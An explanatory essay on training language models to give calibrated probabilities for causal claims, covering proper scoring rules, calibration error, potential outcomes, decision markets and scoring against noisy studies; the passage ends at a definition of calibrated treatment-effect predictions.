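# Training language models to be calibrated about causal claims

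## Calibration, and why causal claims are hard to check

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are sometimes wrong, and their prose often gives little hint of when. One remedy is for the model to state how likely its answer is to be true, for example 70%. These probabilities are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for every other probability.

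Most research on calibration uses questions with a recorded answer, such as the capital of a country or the solution to an equation. But many of the questions people care about are causal, such as whether a reading programme raised test scores or whether a contraceptive pill causes blood clots. A causal claim is about what changes, or would have changed, if someone did something differently, and there is no record of what would have happened otherwise. To train a model to be calibrated about such claims, researchers need a way to score probabilities and a way to decide which causal claims count as true. Meteorologists and statisticians worked out the scoring decades ago, so most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as true.

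### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose model A assesses ten claims, six of which are true. It gives a probability of 80% to five claims and 40% to the other five. Four of the claims at 80% are true, and so are two of the claims at 40%. The stated probabilities match the frequencies exactly, so model A is perfectly calibrated on this very small set.

Model B gives 60% to all ten claims. Six of the ten are true, so 60% is the base rate (the share of true claims in the set) and model B is perfectly calibrated too. But its confidence doesn't help a user tell the true claims from the false ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) state this more generally in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. A constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has zero calibration error, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same score.

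Model B lacks discrimination, the ability to separate true claims from false ones. Researchers usually measure discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the share of all pairs of one true and one false claim in which the true claim has the higher probability, with ties counting half. Model A's ten claims give 24 such pairs. The true claim's probability is higher in twelve, tied in ten and lower in two, so model A's AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71. Model B ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from chance.

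A model can also separate true claims from false ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Model C gives 99% to the six true claims and 90% to the four false ones. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, because AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, but none of the claims it rates at 90% are true. Anyone who knew this pattern could fix model C by relabelling its numbers, which can't help model B.

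### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with a true claim coded 1 and a false one coded 0. A model that assigns a probability of 80% to a claim gets a penalty of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, the penalties for the same forecast are 0.22 if the claim is true and 1.61 if it is false.

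Both rules are proper: a forecaster expects the lowest penalty by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Suppose the forecaster believes a claim has probability p of being true and states q. Then

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= q² − 2pq + p

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty only by stating their true belief. This makes the rule strictly proper. Someone who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 90% and 0.30 if they say 100%. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, the same person's expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so they would do best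 to exaggerate.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. John McCarthy first stated the property clearly in 1956. Public forecasting contests still use scores with this property, including the Brier score at Good Judgment Open and the logarithmic score at Metaculus.

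The choice between the two rules matters most at the extremes. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to predict solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast beat one from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score, 0.184 to 0.193, but its average logarithmic score was infinite. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a mistaken zero as an unforgivable sin. No theorem settles which rule to use, and two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently.

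On the ten claims the two rules happen to agree:

| Model | Probabilities stated | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 40% | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| B | 60% throughout | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% and 90% | 0.32 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues split an average score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The uncertainty term is the score of the best constant forecast, which for ten claims with six true is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model A has no miscalibration and a discrimination of 0.04, so it scores 0.20. Model C has the maximum discrimination, 0.24, but its miscalibration is 0.32, so it scores 0.32, which is worse than always forecasting the base rate. A raw Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of the best constant forecast. If 95% of the claims in a test were true, a constant forecast of 95%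 would score below 0.05.

A probability can describe uncertainty about a claim that is already true or false. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a paper that uses the Brier score to train language models, explains in a footnote that once a model has given its answer, the objective probability that the answer is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about it. Similarly, a drug either causes clots or doesn't, and a probability of 70% describes how sure someone is that it does, given what they know.

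### Expected calibration error and its bins

The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so many papers also report expected calibration error (ECE), which measures calibration alone. ECE is the average gap between a stated probability and the share of claims at that probability that are true. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) writes it as E[ |E[Y | Z] − Z| ], where Z is the stated probability and Y the outcome. Real data seldom contain enough claims at any exact probability, such as 73%, to estimate that share, so evaluators sort the claims into bins, often ten of equal width. For each bin, they compute the gap between the average stated probability and the share of claims that are true. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of claims.

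Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose a bin from 80% to 90% holds ten claims at 81%, all true, and ten at 89%, of which seven are true. The average confidence and the share true are both 85%, so the bin shows no gap. Splitting the bin in two reveals a 19-point gap in each half. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it. Very narrow bins, however, make the measured gaps noisy. With one claim per bin, a claim at 70% shows a gap of either 30 or 70 points, however good the model. By the paper's approximation, once the bins are narrow enough to reveal an error, using four times as many bins roughly doubles the number of test answers needed to detect it equally well.

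The choice of bins can change ECE substantially. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed ECE for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects. With bins of equal width, ECE was 0.082 for ten bins, 0.095 for fifteen and 0.102 for twenty. With ten bins holding equal numbers of answers, it fell to 0.051. The model's answers and stated confidences were the same throughout. ECE varies this way partly because models tend to state a few round numbers, such as 90 and 95, so a slight shift in a bin's edge can move many answers at once. Definitions of ECE also vary. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, a study of causal graphs, square each gap between confidence and accuracy, so a uniform error of ten points counts as 0.01 instead of 0.10. For these reasons, comparing ECE figures across papers is risky, and comparisons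 within one paper deserve more trust.

### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

All these measures need a probability to work on, and there are three common ways to get one from a language model.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The model writes a number next to its answer, which researchers call verbalised confidence. This takes a single response and no access to the model's internals. Users can also read the number, and a training reward can be based on it.

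Another source is the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens it generates. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate. For a yes-or-no question, one can compare the two answers directly. If "Yes" has probability 0.66 and "No" has 0.09, with the rest spread over other words, the confidence in "Yes" is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.09), or 88%. Longer answers need some kind of average. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which gives 0.74 for three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. This average partly reflects how predictable the wording was, so a true statement that the model could have phrased in many ways may get a low figure.

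Agreement between a model's responses can measure its confidence without a stated number or token probabilities. Researchers can ask the model the same question, say, ten times, with some randomness in its sampling, and use the share of responses that give the most common answer as its confidence. Kumar and colleagues also try agreement across five differently worded prompts and across several models. But a model can be consistently wrong. *Mind the Generation Process* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1" in eight samples out of ten, which gives a confidence of 0.8 in a false answer. A causal myth common in the training text could produce the same pattern.

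*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also treats hedges such as "probably" as a confidence signal, and maps them to a distribution of probabilities. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared verbal confidence, agreement and signals from the model's internal activations. It found that they are not interchangeable, and that agreement took about ten times as much compute. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured.

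### Four kinds of causal claim

Everything so far applies to any claim with a known answer. Causal claims differ a lot in what would make them true, so it helps to separate them into four kinds.

One kind of causal claim is about the size of an average effect, for example "the new reading programme raised first-graders' scores by five points on average". Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, imagines a state education director who must choose one reading programme for every first-grader. The director needs to know the average effect, even though it may not describe any individual child well.

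A claim can also concern a direct link in a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their immediate effects. Kumar and colleagues use the chain viral exposure → infection → positive test. Exposure affects the test result only through infection, so "exposure directly causes a positive test" is false in this graph. Directness depends on which variables the graph includes. If infection were removed, an arrow from exposure to the test would be correct. Direct links are also scarce. In AsiaM, one of their smaller graphs, 8 of the 42 ordered pairs of variables are direct links. A model that stated 19% for every pair would have perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.15 without distinguishing direct links from other pairs.

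General statements such as "smoking causes cancer" don't include a number or specify a population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) compares them to "mosquitos carry the West Nile virus", which is true although most mosquitos do not. A general causal statement can be true even if it has no instances. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, though nobody has ever drunk one.

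Lastly, some claims are about the cause of a single event, such as "the drought caused the famine". These claims don't imply general causal claims, and aren't implied by them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a golfer's ball hits a tree and rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, even though hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. A model might well be calibrated about one kind of causal claim but badly miscalibrated about another.

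### Two potential outcomes, one observation

Statisticians express causal claims in terms of two potential outcomes for each person, the result with the treatment and the result without it. The effect on that person is the difference between the two. In Holland's example, a fourth-grader could spend a year on either a novel arithmetic programme or the standard one. The child has a potential test score under each programme but can take only one that year. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the effect on that person can't be observed either. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

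The table below gives both scores for four imaginary pupils.

| Pupil | Score with new programme | Score with standard programme | Effect | Programme taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | +10 | new |
| 2 | 55 | 55 | 0 | standard |
| 3 | 80 | 85 | −5 | standard |
| 4 | 65 | 50 | +15 | new |

The average effect is +5. But no school could draw up this table, because, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out, we can observe only half of it. The school sees scores of 70 and 65 from the pupils on the new programme and 55 and 85 from the others. These average 67.5 and 70, so the new programme appears to have lowered scores by 2.5 points. The comparison is misleading because pupil 3, who does well under either programme, happened to take the standard one.

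Holland describes two broad ways around the problem. A laboratory scientist assumes that a piece of equipment behaves the same today as it did yesterday, and compares the two days. A statistician estimates the average effect instead of the effect on an individual, ideally by assigning people to treatments at random so that assignment doesn't depend on how well anyone would have done. Chance can still produce an unlucky split among four pupils, but it would matter much less among four thousand. Both methods rely on assumptions that nobody can fully test.

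This makes calibration hard to measure for causal claims. Scoring the ten claims required knowing whether each was true. We can look up the capital of France, but no observation can show whether "the programme helped pupil 1" is true. For "the programme helped on average", we have only an estimate, which has its own error.

### Why causal answers stay in dispute

The missing outcome is one reason informed people disagree about a causal claim, and even perfect records would not supply it. It matters more for some claims than for others. Holland notes that someone who flicks a light switch feels able to know both outcomes, because it is plausible that nothing else in the room changed. They would lose that confidence if the light had been flickering on its own beforehand. Two teachers arguing over whether the programme helped pupil 1 have no comparable assumption to rely on.

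Other disputes come from vague wording. "The programme raised attendance" does not specify which schools, over what period, or whether a tenth of a percentage point counts. Two experts could accept every figure in an evaluation and still assign that sentence probabilities of 90% and 40%. Claims also often omit the comparison, though an effect is always relative to some alternative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul's smoking a pack a day seems to be a cause of his lung cancer when compared with not smoking, but not when compared with smoking two packs. The way to resolve these disputes is to rewrite the claim more precisely before asking anyone for a probability.

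People can also be precise and still mean different quantities. The quantity a causal question asks for is its estimand. In the table above, the average effect is +5 over all four pupils, +12.5 over the two who took the new programme and −2.5 over the two who did not. "The effect was more than ten points" is therefore true only of the second average. The encyclopedia gives a medical example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. Birth control pills promote thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes thrombosis. If the two effects are equal in size, they cancel, and the pills have no net effect on thrombosis even though they cause it along one path. An answer key that contains only "yes" or "no" assumes one of these estimands without stating which, so a model that correctly answers the question about the other loses marks.

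Probabilities are best suited to weak or conflicting evidence. If the studies are few or disagree, a middling probability is the right response, and better studies should move it. More data of the same kind may not settle the question, though. The chains A → B → C and C → B → A can produce the same correlations, and Kumar and colleagues note that observational data can't always distinguish such graphs. An experiment that changes A and measures C would distinguish them.

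The remaining disputes are about what "cause" means, and no experiment can settle them. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a short introduction from Cambridge, reviews six main families of theory, including those based on regularities, counterfactual dependence and physical processes, and concludes that none provides a complete reductive analysis. The theories also disagree about particular cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a terminally ill patient dies from an accidental overdose of morphine. Nearly everyone judges that the morphine caused her death, but she would have died of the disease anyway, so simply asking whether she would have died without the morphine can give the wrong answer. Philosophers and statisticians also disagree about what can count as a cause. Holland holds that schooling can be a cause of a test score but race or gender cannot, because a cause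 must be something to which each person could have been exposed or not. He acknowledges that Hume and Mill set no such limit.

Claims about omissions are just as hard to check. Suppose Abigail goes on holiday, her neighbour Byron promises to water her plant but forgets, and the plant dies. It sounds natural to blame Byron's failure to water it, but strange to blame the same failure by Chris, another neighbour, who had promised nothing. Some philosophers would count both omissions as causes and explain the difference by what people find worth mentioning, while others deny that omissions can be causes. Every fact in the story is known, so a probability of 50% on "Chris's not watering the plant caused its death" would reflect uncertainty about the meaning of "caused", and a scorer would have to choose a theory of causation before marking it.

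## Theory: which causal claims a scoring rule can score

A scoring rule compares a forecast with an outcome, so it can't reward honesty about an outcome that nobody will see. Suppose a town is certain to build a cycle lane. Two forecasters agree on how likely accidents are to rise with the lane, but one puts the probability of a rise without it at 20% and the other at 90%. The town can base their payment only on their answers and on what happens once the lane exists. Both forecasters therefore expect the same payment for the same answers, so the best-paid answers are the same for both, even though their honest answers differ. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014).

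A causal claim compares the outcomes of two courses of action, and at least one of those outcomes is never observed. A scorer needs a substitute for each missing outcome, and how good that substitute can be depends on the kind of claim.

### Conditional and interventional forecasts

To approach a causal question, organizers of a forecasting contest can ask how many people will die if the government mandates face masks and how many will die if it does not, then cancel the question whose condition turns out to be false. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) warns against treating the difference between the two answers as the effect of the mandate, because high mortality can also lead to a mandate. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may still expect more deaths in cases where the government requires them.

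This example uses invented numbers to show how large the error can be. A severe wave of disease and a mild one are equally likely, but the government is much more likely to act in the severe one.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this wave | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the government adopts a mandate | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of high deaths without a mandate | 0.7 | 0.2 |
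| Probability of high deaths with a mandate | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The mandate lowers the chance of high deaths by 0.10 in either wave. But 80% of mandates come in severe waves, and only 20% of the cases without a mandate do. The correct conditional forecasts are therefore

P(high deaths | mandate) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

P(high deaths | no mandate) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30

The gap is +0.20, as if mandates killed people. To get the effect, one has to imagine imposing or withholding the mandate from outside, which leaves the two waves equally likely:

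P(high deaths | do(mandate)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

P(high deaths | do(no mandate)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The difference is now −0.10, which is the true effect.

A proper scoring rule makes this problem worse by rewarding the conditional answers. On the question about what happens with a mandate, a forecaster who says 0.50 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while one who gives the interventional answer, 0.35, has a worse 0.2725. A language model trained on thousands of resolved questions of this type could become perfectly calibrated on them and still get the sign of the effect wrong.

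Dynomight's essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives examples where the reason for the gap is less obvious. In one, traders bet on Tesla's share price in six months, and the bets stand only if the board fires Elon Musk next week. The later price can't cause the dismissal, which rules out one kind of reverse causation. But a dismissal might reveal that the chair of the board had come to hate Musk and would harm the company in other ways. Traders would then predict a low price after a dismissal even if they thought a new chief executive would do slightly better than Musk.

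The two kinds of forecast are the same when the forecaster knows everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. If the question specifies a severe wave, the conditional forecasts are 0.6 and 0.7, and their difference is the effect. The same holds for a mild wave, where the forecasts are 0.1 and 0.2. In practice, it is hard to be sure that a question specifies everything relevant.

Another option is to ask the interventional question directly. Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to assume that the government implements the policy immediately, with all else equal. This wording specifies the right quantity, but no outcome can resolve the question, so they score each forecaster against other forecasters' answers. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) separates conditional from interventional questions and resolves the interventional ones by replaying a simulated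 game.

### Randomising the action

In the real world, the standard remedy is to choose the action at random. If the government decided on mandates by coin toss, severe waves would make up half of the cases with a mandate and half of those without. The conditional forecasts would then match the interventional ones, at 0.35 and 0.45. Only one of the two questions would resolve each time, but over many coin tosses a scorer could check both sets of forecasts.

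Scoring gets more complicated when the forecasts guide the decision. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders bet on the result of each available action. The decision maker uses the prices to choose an action, and bets on the others are void. Chen and colleagues show how this can reward lying. In their example, a company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. Market prices currently imply a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

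If the expert corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind. The solar bets are then void, and the expert earns nothing because they left the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert is rewarded for correcting the solar forecast. Under the scoring rule in the example, the expert expects to gain 2/9 by lying and 0 by telling the truth. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had already shown in 2010 that no scoring formula makes honesty strictly best for an expert if the decision maker always uses a fixed rule to choose actions from forecasts.

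Chen and colleagues' solution requires the decision maker to give every action some chance of being chosen, however small, and to divide the score for the chosen action by that chance. The score is multiplied by 20 for an action with a 5% chance, and by about 1.05 for an action with a 95% chance. This weighting cancels out the chances on average, so the expert expects the same score as if every action had been tried. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the rarely marked ones carry more weight.

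*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) points out that forecasters don't need to know the exact chance of each action in advance, as long as they trust that none is zero. But the decision maker must sometimes take an action that everyone expects to be worse, and the less likely that action is to be chosen, the more the scores depend on a few rare cases. To avoid this, *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests asking for forecasts of observable proxies for each action's consequences. The scores then don't depend on the decision, though they are only as relevant as the proxies.

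Random selection is much easier to justify when the action is only to check a claim, because nobody has to adopt a bad policy. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that collected forecasts of whether social science findings would replicate. Researchers could afford to repeat only about 250 studies from a pool of 3,000 publications. If every study had a 5% chance of selection, for example, the market would multiply the payoffs on selected studies by twenty, which would give traders reason to take every study seriously. People who train language models could do the same with a large set of causal claims by testing a random few and weighting the scores, though someone would have to run the experiments.

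If the decision maker always follows the advice, a scoring rule can elicit much less. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. Applying the Brier score to the prediction encourages the expert to recommend something predictable, because a certain failure earns a better score than a promising but uncertain action. They prove that a rule which never rewards bad recommendations can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and how much value to expect from it. Such a rule works like letting the expert buy shares in the project. For causal claims, the recommendation therefore reveals which action the expert thinks is better, but not by how much, since that would also require an honest forecast for the rejected action.

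### Can conditional markets still guide policy?

Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy, and its critics and defenders have argued for years about how much confounding matters in practice. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by the pseudonymous Anders_H, describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton becomes president. In this example, who leads North Korea affects both the election and the risk of attack, so the price reflects what a Clinton win would suggest about North Korea's leader as well as the effect of her presidency.

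In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson accepts that the problem exists but thinks it is manageable. He argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision draws on information that prices don't reflect. In the mandate example, officials respond to the severity of the wave, which forecasters don't know. If officials could trade, or published what they knew just before deciding, prices would reflect the severity and the gap would become −0.10. Hanson therefore recommends letting insiders trade and clearly announcing when the decision will be made.

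Dynomight's reply uses two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and bets on the other are void. As far as anyone knows, A is the better choice. But if traders expect to learn which way B lands before the market closes, a bet on B is worth nearly a dollar, because it will stand only if B always lands heads. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders did bid B far above A. But once the organiser revealed which way B lands, the closing prices were correct.

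Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, takes this to confirm that the trouble arises when prices form first, then information arrives, and then someone decides. Dynomight also described a version in which the decision might come on any day, without warning, so even the final prices could be misleading. Hanson proposes holding a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

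*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that putting the market in charge won't remove the bias, because traders can create the confounding themselves. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would waste half a billion dollars. If traders believe the market would approve the bull only when the economy is strong, they will expect prosperity if it is built and bid up the price in the market conditional on building it, so the bull will be approved. This shows that a bad equilibrium is possible, but not how often one would arise. The essay's real-world evidence is a set of markets at Ford that were too optimistic about which new car features customers would like, but Ford may have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them.

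Both sides discuss randomising a small share of decisions. In the mandate example, the result depends on which decisions are randomised and which cases the bets cover. If a coin toss replaces 5% of the government's decisions and the bets cover all cases, the gap shrinks only from +0.20 to +0.185. Closing it would require randomising two thirds of decisions. Hanson prefers to randomly reject 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. If forecasters still predict deaths across all cases without a mandate, their forecast moves only from 0.30 to 0.31. If they predict deaths only for the random rejections, as a reader commenting on Hanson's post suggests, their forecast is 0.60, because severe waves make up 80% of those cases, just as they do among the adopted mandates. Subtracting this from the 0.50 forecast with a mandate gives −0.10, the correct effect for the cases in which the government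 wanted to act.

Traders who care about the decision can manipulate a market that settles bets only on random decisions. In an example from *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a bad contractor bids up the price of its own selection. Only 1% of the bets settle, so it could afford to risk roughly 160 times the value of the contract. Chen and colleagues' proof does not cover this contractor, because they assume that experts don't care which action the decision maker takes.

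A language model can't influence past decisions, so training it on questions about them creates no incentive to manipulate them. But the training data can still be confounded. If the model is trained on policies that governments chose for their own reasons, it learns to make conditional forecasts rather than estimate causal effects, however carefully the trainers score its answers.

### Scoring effect sizes against a noisy study

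A randomised experiment supplies an estimate of an average effect, and the estimate contains error. For a forecast of the effect's size, this turns out to do little harm. Write the estimate as the true effect plus an error that averages zero. If the forecaster states q, then

(q − estimate)² = (q − effect)² − 2(q − effect) × error + error²

The middle term averages zero, which leaves

expected squared error = (q − effect)² + variance of the error.

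The last term, the noise in the study's estimate, adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected penalty, so it does not change which forecast is best. Suppose a reading programme raises scores by five points and a trial measures this with a standard error of three. A forecast of five has an expected penalty of 9, and forecasts of two and eight each have 18. With more noise, scorers need more studies to tell good forecasters from bad ones. They should also test two models on the same studies, because a model tested on small, noisy trials will have worse scores.

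The argument depends on the errors averaging zero, but in published studies they often don't. Suppose a journal accepts a trial of the reading programme only if the estimated gain is statistically significant, which here means above about 5.9 points. The published estimates would then average about eight points, and a model trained on them would score best by forecasting eight. The scorer needs every trial, or at least a selection that doesn't depend on the results.

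Squared error also elicits only a best guess. A forecaster does best to state the average of what they believe about the effect, however certain they are. To measure confidence, the scorer has to ask for a probability distribution, and then the study's noise does matter. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the effect is a normal distribution with a mean of five points and a standard deviation of two. The trial's result also includes sampling error, with a standard deviation of three, so the forecaster's distribution for the result has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. If the scorer compares the stated distribution directly with the trial's result, the forecaster does best to state a standard deviation of 3.6 instead of 2.

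The same mismatch affects interval forecasts. This forecaster's honest 90% interval for the effect runs from about 1.7 to 8.3, but only 64% of trial results would fall inside it. A scorer who treated those results as the true effect would call a calibrated forecaster overconfident, and training on that score would teach a model to exaggerate its uncertainty.

Weather forecasters have the same problem because their instruments are imperfect. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) distinguishes the unobserved true value from the recorded one. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) adds the measurement noise to the forecast before scoring it. In the example, the forecaster states a standard deviation of 2, and the scorer widens it to 3.6 using the trial's standard error, then applies an ordinary proper rule. The forecaster again gets the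 best expected score by reporting what it believes about the effect. The method needs a realistic standard error. The usual one covers chance differences between the groups, but not, for example, errors from pupils dropping out or tests measuring the wrong skill.

### Scoring the claim that something works

People often want a probability for a yes-or-no claim, such as "the programme works". A simple way to score that probability is to count the claim as true if a single study finds a statistically significant benefit. Liu, Gordon and colleagues describe a single replication as only a proxy for the truth, so probabilities that are calibrated to study results may not be calibrated to whether the claim is true.

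Two error rates determine how much it matters. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it reports one that doesn't. Take a power of 0.8, a false-positive rate of 0.05, and a forecaster who is 80% sure that the programme works. The chance of a significant result is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.65

A proper rule applied to the study's result therefore gives the best expected score to an answer of 0.65. Someone certain that the programme works should answer only 0.80, and someone certain that it doesn't should answer 0.05. A model trained this way would learn to predict study results, so it would look underconfident to anyone who took its numbers as the probability that programmes work.

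The scorer can undo the distortion by changing the label. Let s be 1 if the study is significant and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if the programme really works and 0 if not. The average value of s is 0.80 when y is 1 and 0.05 when y is 0, so

average of s = 0.05 + 0.75y

Rearranging gives a corrected label, (s − 0.05)/0.75, which is 1.27 for a significant study and −0.07 for a non-significant one. Neither number is a possible truth value, but the label's average is y. For the forecaster who is 80% sure, the expected label is (0.65 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.80, so saying 0.80 minimizes the average squared difference between the forecast and the label.

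Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, extend the correction to any proper rule by adjusting the score instead of the label. After a significant study in this example, the forecaster's penalty is

(0.95 × penalty if true − 0.20 × penalty if false) / 0.75

and after a non-significant one it is

(0.80 × penalty if false − 0.05 × penalty if true) / 0.75

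On average, these equal the penalty the forecaster would have received if the truth were known. With the Brier score, this gives the same incentives as the corrected label. With the logarithmic score, it is risky because the subtracted term after a significant study grows without limit as the forecast approaches 100%, so a model could receive a very large reward for claiming certainty. Rare non-significant results would offset this on average, but a training run might include too few of them.

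The correction also adds noise. For claims that have an 80% chance of being true, the corrected label has about 2.5 times the variance of the true answer, so a scorer needs about 2.5 times as many claims to distinguish two forecasters equally well. If the studies had a power of 0.2, the factor would be about 39. When power equals the false-positive rate, the study carries no information about the truth, and the formula divides by zero.

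Above all, the scorer has to know both error rates. Power is harder to know than the false-positive rate because it depends on the size of the true effect, which is usually part of the dispute. If the scorer assumes a power of 0.8 and it is really 0.5, a forecaster who is 80% sure that the programme works should say 0.48 to get the best expected score, and the scorer would mistake that for the forecaster's corrected probability.

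"Works" also needs a definition. If it means any benefit above zero, it includes effects so small that a study would detect them barely more often than its false-positive rate. The scorer has to set a smallest effect that counts and decide how to treat effects just below it. It may be simpler to ask the model for the probability that a particular study will find a significant benefit, score that answer directly, and afterwards convert it into a probability that the intervention works. An answer of 0.65 becomes (0.65 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.80. The conversion needs the same error rates, but mistakes in them no longer affect training.

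### The cause of a single outcome

Claims about individual cases are harder to score, and more data of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a very large randomised trial finds that 60% of treated patients recover and 40% of untreated ones do. These results don't determine how many people the treatment made the difference for. There are four types of patient: those who recover only if treated, either way, neither way, or only if untreated. The two populations below would produce the same trial results.

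| Type of patient | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers only if treated | 20% | 60% |
| Recovers either way | 40% | 0% |
| Recovers neither way | 40% | 0% |
| Recovers only if untreated | 0% | 40% |

In both populations, the first two rows add up to 60%, the recovery rate with treatment, and the second and fourth add up to 40%, the rate without it. The trial shows only that the share of people the treatment helps is 20 percentage points larger than the share it harms. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved in 2000 that with trial results like these, the share helped can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and that the trial can't narrow the range further.

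The answer to a question about one patient has a similar range. Maria took the treatment and recovered, and someone asks whether the treatment was the reason. Among treated patients who recovered, the share who needed the treatment is 20/60 in population 1 and 60/60 in population 2. If we know nothing else about Maria, the probability that she needed it is between 33% and 100%. A scorer could mark an answer of 20% as inconsistent with the trial, but has no basis for preferring 40% to 95%.

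Further knowledge can narrow the range. If doctors are sure that the treatment never prevents a recovery, the bottom row must be zero, population 1 is the only possibility, and Maria's probability is 33%. Information about patients can also narrow it. Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two equal groups. In one, 90% recover with treatment and 10% without, and in the other, 30% recover with treatment and 70% without. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but applying the same limits to each group puts the share helped between 40% and 60%. Unless such knowledge narrows the range to a single value, a trainer who rewards one exact probability is assuming which value in the range is correct.

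### Calibrated predictions of treatment effects

Although nobody can observe one person's effect, statisticians can check whether predicted effects are right on average. They call a predictor calibrated if, among all the people for whom it predicts an effect of a given size, the average effect is that size. In symbols, if τ(X) is the predicted effect for a person with characteristics X, and Y(1) and Y(0) are that person's outcomes with and without treatment, then

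E[Y(1) − Y(0) | τ(X) = t] = t for every t.

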